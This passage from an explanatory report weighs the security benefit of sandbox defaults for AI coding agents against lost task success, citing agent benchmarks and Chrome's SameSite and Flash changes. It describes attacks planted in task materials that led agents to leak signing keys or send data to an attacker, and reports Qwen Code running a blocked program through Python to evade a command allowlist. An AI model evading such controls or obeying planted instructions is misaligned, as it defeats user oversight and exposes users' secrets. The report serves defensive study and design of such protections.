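| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |

On average, the 12 agents lost about 12 points when they lost administrator rights and about 2 more when the strict policy added its other limits. Every agent lost more at the first step than at the second. Luna lost 15.3 points and then 2.7 more. Grok lost 9.0 points and then regained 1.9, though the gain may be due to chance.

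Vendors can avoid much of the first loss. On a laptop, an agent normally runs with its user's ordinary rights, so a sandbox doesn't take administrator rights away. A hosted agent can have administrator rights inside a virtual machine, as Docker's agents do, with the machine's boundary providing the protection.

But the two-point drop may understate the effect of the network and file limits, because the restrictions overlap. A task that already fails because the agent can't install a system package can't fail again when the system folders become read-only. If the researchers had added the network and file limits first, those limits would probably have accounted for more of the loss. The restrictions also raised some agents' costs considerably. Grok's bill for the 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $81.59 without administrator rights, and to $123.49 with the network and file limits as well.

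The allowlist was also generous, since the researchers adapted it from the default list for Claude Code on the web, which included the main package registries. An agent that starts offline, as Codex cloud does, could lose more. The agents could read files as before, so the study doesn't measure the effect of hiding credentials.

### Where the losses came from

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strict policy. Six require the agent to write to a protected system folder, and one needs a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. For each of the other 82, the researchers found or wrote a solution that obeyed the policy. They also corrected some checks that rejected valid solutions. With those corrections, the strict policy lowered average success on the 82 tasks from 72.5% to 65.1%, about half the loss on the full set.

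Most of the remaining loss came from tasks whose usual solution no longer worked. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still passed under the strict policy, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore get a good idea of what a policy will disrupt by running known solutions in the sandbox before it pays to run any agents.

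The agents rarely gave up. In most of the extra failures, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. The researchers also ran Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both. Success stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding tools from source code.

Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, some of which may have come from automatic retries by package installers. An agent that sees only an error may not realise that a policy caused it. Telling the agent which hosts it may use would probably prevent some of these refusals, but the study did not test that.

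The loss also depends on the program around the model. Grok lost 7.1 points with Grok Build but 13.9 with Codex. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little. Terminal-Bench also gives agents full control of a container, so its tasks may need administrator rights more often than everyday programming does. The study did not test whether the restrictions stopped any attacks.

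### Measuring cost and protection together

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2, on 23 tasks whose materials contained attacks. It compared runs with a particular protection on and off, and measured separately whether the agent did the requested work and whether the attacks succeeded.

| Protection | Requested work, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
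|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Review of permission requests by a second model | 95.4% → 77.1% | 95.6% → 29.2% |

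How much work network isolation prevents depends on the choice of tasks. Of the 660 checks on requested work, 180 needed the network, and isolation reduced the number of these that passed from 163 to 2. Among the other 480, the number went from 437 to 436. In one case, the agent needed a package registry to install a dependency, and the installation also sent data to an attacker. A rule that allowed the registry but not the attacker's server might have stopped the leak without stopping the work.

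File limits offer the best trade-off between security and usefulness. When Codex could write only to the project and temporary folders, attack success fell from 100% to zero, and the agent did slightly more of the requested work. The corresponding setting in Claude Code did not change attack success, so the two products differ widely around the average in the table.

Blocking specific commands improved the agent's work because some attacks had spoiled it, for instance by getting the agent to copy a signing key into a report. But an attacker who knew which commands were blocked could use a different one. Allowlists of commands have a similar weakness. Qwen Code refused to run an unapproved program, then ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist.

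Some of the losses come from how a product implements a protection. The whole 20-point loss from treating the project as untrusted came from Gemini CLI, which would not start. The other four agents in that comparison completed all the requested work. With review by a second model, Codex lost 0.8 points and Qwen Code lost 44.6.

These percentages come from two to four tasks per protection and a single model, so they won't predict what a particular company would lose. But they are good evidence that some strong defaults cause little loss. Yet in the 40 coding agents that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 83 of the 175 protections the researchers could confirm were off until users switched them on.

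### The SameSite cookie default

Browser makers have tried several ways of tightening a default. Google accepted 9–13% more memory use for Site Isolation, which required little work from websites. Browser makers let each site decide whether to set a Content Security Policy, and most sites still have none. Google's change to the SameSite cookie rule lies between these approaches, because the protection applied by default but sites could opt out.

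In February 2020, Chrome 80 began withholding unlabelled cookies from most requests that start on other sites. Sites that needed the old behaviour, such as a login service used across several sites, could keep it by labelling their cookies (9to5Google, 2020).

Google began with a small share of users, watched for problems and contacted sites about their labels. It paused the change on 3 April. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) gave the pandemic as the reason, and Search Engine Journal quoted Google's concern for banking, grocery, government and healthcare sites. Mike West of Google was more candid in a message quoted by Veditz (2020), an engineer at Mozilla. West wrote that the change had reached about half of Chrome's stable-version users, and that Google had withdrawn it after "some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time".

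Google kept the new rule on for half the users of Chrome's test versions so it could continue to find problems. It then scheduled the staged rollout to resume on 14 July, according to Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020).

Site developers had to do most of the work, but many only had to add a label. They also knew which of their cookies had to work on other sites, so they were the right people to decide on exceptions. However, these exceptions never expire, and a careless developer can label every cookie permissively.

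### The removal of Flash

Flash, a plug-in for video, animation and games, was much harder to replace. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reported in July 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Chromium's *Flash Roadmap* lists the restrictions Google added before and after that announcement.

| Date | Change in Chrome |
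|---|---|
| September 2015 | Small, inessential Flash items wait for a click |
| December 2016 to October 2017 | Chrome asks before running Flash, at first only on sites the user rarely visits |
| September 2018 | Permission ends when the browser restarts |
| July 2019 | Flash is off unless the user enables it in the settings |
| August 2020 | Companies can no longer use wildcards in their lists of exceptions |
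| January 2021 | Chrome removes Flash |

Google first planned to exempt the ten sites with the most Flash use for a year (LaForge, 2016, *Intent to implement*). Developers who replied to the plan objected. One pointed out that Yahoo, which was on the list, had recently carried a large campaign of malicious advertisements, so a popular site was not necessarily safe. Google instead scored how much each user engaged with a site, and asked for permission on sites that scored below a threshold. It raised the threshold from 1 to 100 over ten months. At one stage it gave an eighth of users the next threshold early, to measure the effect.

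Google often provided a substitute before it removed something. Advertisers had used tiny Flash items to check whether an advertisement was on the screen. Chrome added a standard feature for this in version 51 and blocked most of the tiny items in version 53. It let sites keep their own tiny Flash items for about another year, to give small developers time to adapt. For old YouTube videos embedded in other sites, Chrome switched to the newer player automatically, so the sites' owners did not have to change anything.

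Flash developers were hurt the most. In May 2016, someone from a games company asked whether Google planned to remove Flash, so that the company could prepare to rewrite its games from scratch. Google gave no end date until July 2017. That still left developers more than three years to prepare, but an earlier answer would have spared them a year of guessing. It helped that Adobe, which made Flash, had agreed to end it. Tyson (2021) reported that Adobe began blocking Flash content on 12 January 2021.

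### Why third-party cookies survived

Google failed to remove third-party cookies, which advertising companies use to follow people from site to site. In 2019 it announced a project to replace them and eventually end them in Chrome, according to CPO Magazine's *Google Seemingly Surrenders on Third Party Cookies*. VideoWeek (2025) reported that in July 2024 Google decided to keep them and promised a new way for users to choose. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt, although Chrome's Incognito mode still blocks these cookies by default.

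Chavez (2025) explained in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry still disagreed about the change. Google had given them years of warning and built alternatives, so those steps are not enough by themselves to bring agreement.

The SameSite change affected many of the same cookies, but a site that depended on them could add a label and keep using them. The phase-out could not include a similar exception for advertisers without defeating its purpose. Users would have gained privacy, while publishers and advertisers would have borne much of the cost. Google also sells advertising, and British regulators had been formally involved since 2022. A default is hard to impose when the people it burdens gain little from it and can resist effectively.

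### What agent vendors could copy now

Agent vendors are in a better position than browser vendors were, because the developer who loses some convenience to a sandbox is usually also the one whose keys it protects. They also don't need millions of website owners to agree. But their users can switch the sandbox off, so vendors have a strong reason to find out what a new default will break.

Suppose a strict default would stop 95% of leaks, but 30% of users turn it off. If all users face the same risk, it stops about 67% of leaks overall. A looser default that would stop 80% of leaks, and that only 5% of users turn off, stops 76%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why vendors should measure how many people disable a sandbox as well as how many attacks it blocks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden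 on users too, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this.

Before enforcing a stricter rule, a vendor could spend some weeks recording, with users' consent, what the rule would have blocked. It could also run a project's own build and tests in the stricter sandbox, without an agent. *Permission Denied* suggests that the change will do little harm if they pass.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test, which removes one permission at a time and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. The test is designed to find malicious instructions in project files. It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, taking an average of 44 seconds and costing an average of $0.22 per file. A vendor could use the same method to find default permissions that common tasks don't need, but it would have to test many tasks, because a permission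 that one task never uses may be essential to another.

Vendors could then introduce the new default in stages, starting with new projects, where nobody yet relies on open access. Existing projects could keep their old permissions until a published date. After that, the user would approve each host or service the project needs, and the vendor would store those approvals where the agent can't change them. Like Chrome's permissions for Flash, the approvals should lapse unless the user renews them. Requiring renewal at every restart would be too much for a coding tool, but once every few months seems reasonable.

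A stricter default can also make the product more pleasant to use. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes how Cursor 2.0 ran commands automatically in a sandbox without network access, so users lost some access but saw fewer prompts. The change still broke some users' work, such as the database tests mentioned earlier. Cursor's default now allows connections to a preset list of hosts.

### Does a shorter history help?

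Browser makers had to support pages that no one had maintained for years. An agent can often find another way to do its work when a policy blocks it, and most runs in *Permission Denied* still succeeded under the strict policy. Agents also receive their tasks as text, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can therefore work out permissions for each task, which was never practical for human employees. A strict default would then be less disruptive, because the software could grant what a task needs at the start. But the software will sometimes choose badly, and an attacker who can influence the task description may get more access than the user intended.

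Agents run tools that are much older than they are, and many installation scripts assume administrator rights and an open network. Agents did worst on the tasks where those assumptions failed. Vendors can reduce this problem by installing common tools in advance, but they can't rewrite every project's build scripts.

On balance, tightening defaults is easier for agent vendors than it was for browser makers, but it will get harder as companies build more automated work on today's permissions. At least one vendor, Zed, has already adopted a strict default. Its agent's terminal now starts with no network access and can't write outside the project or to Git's own folder.
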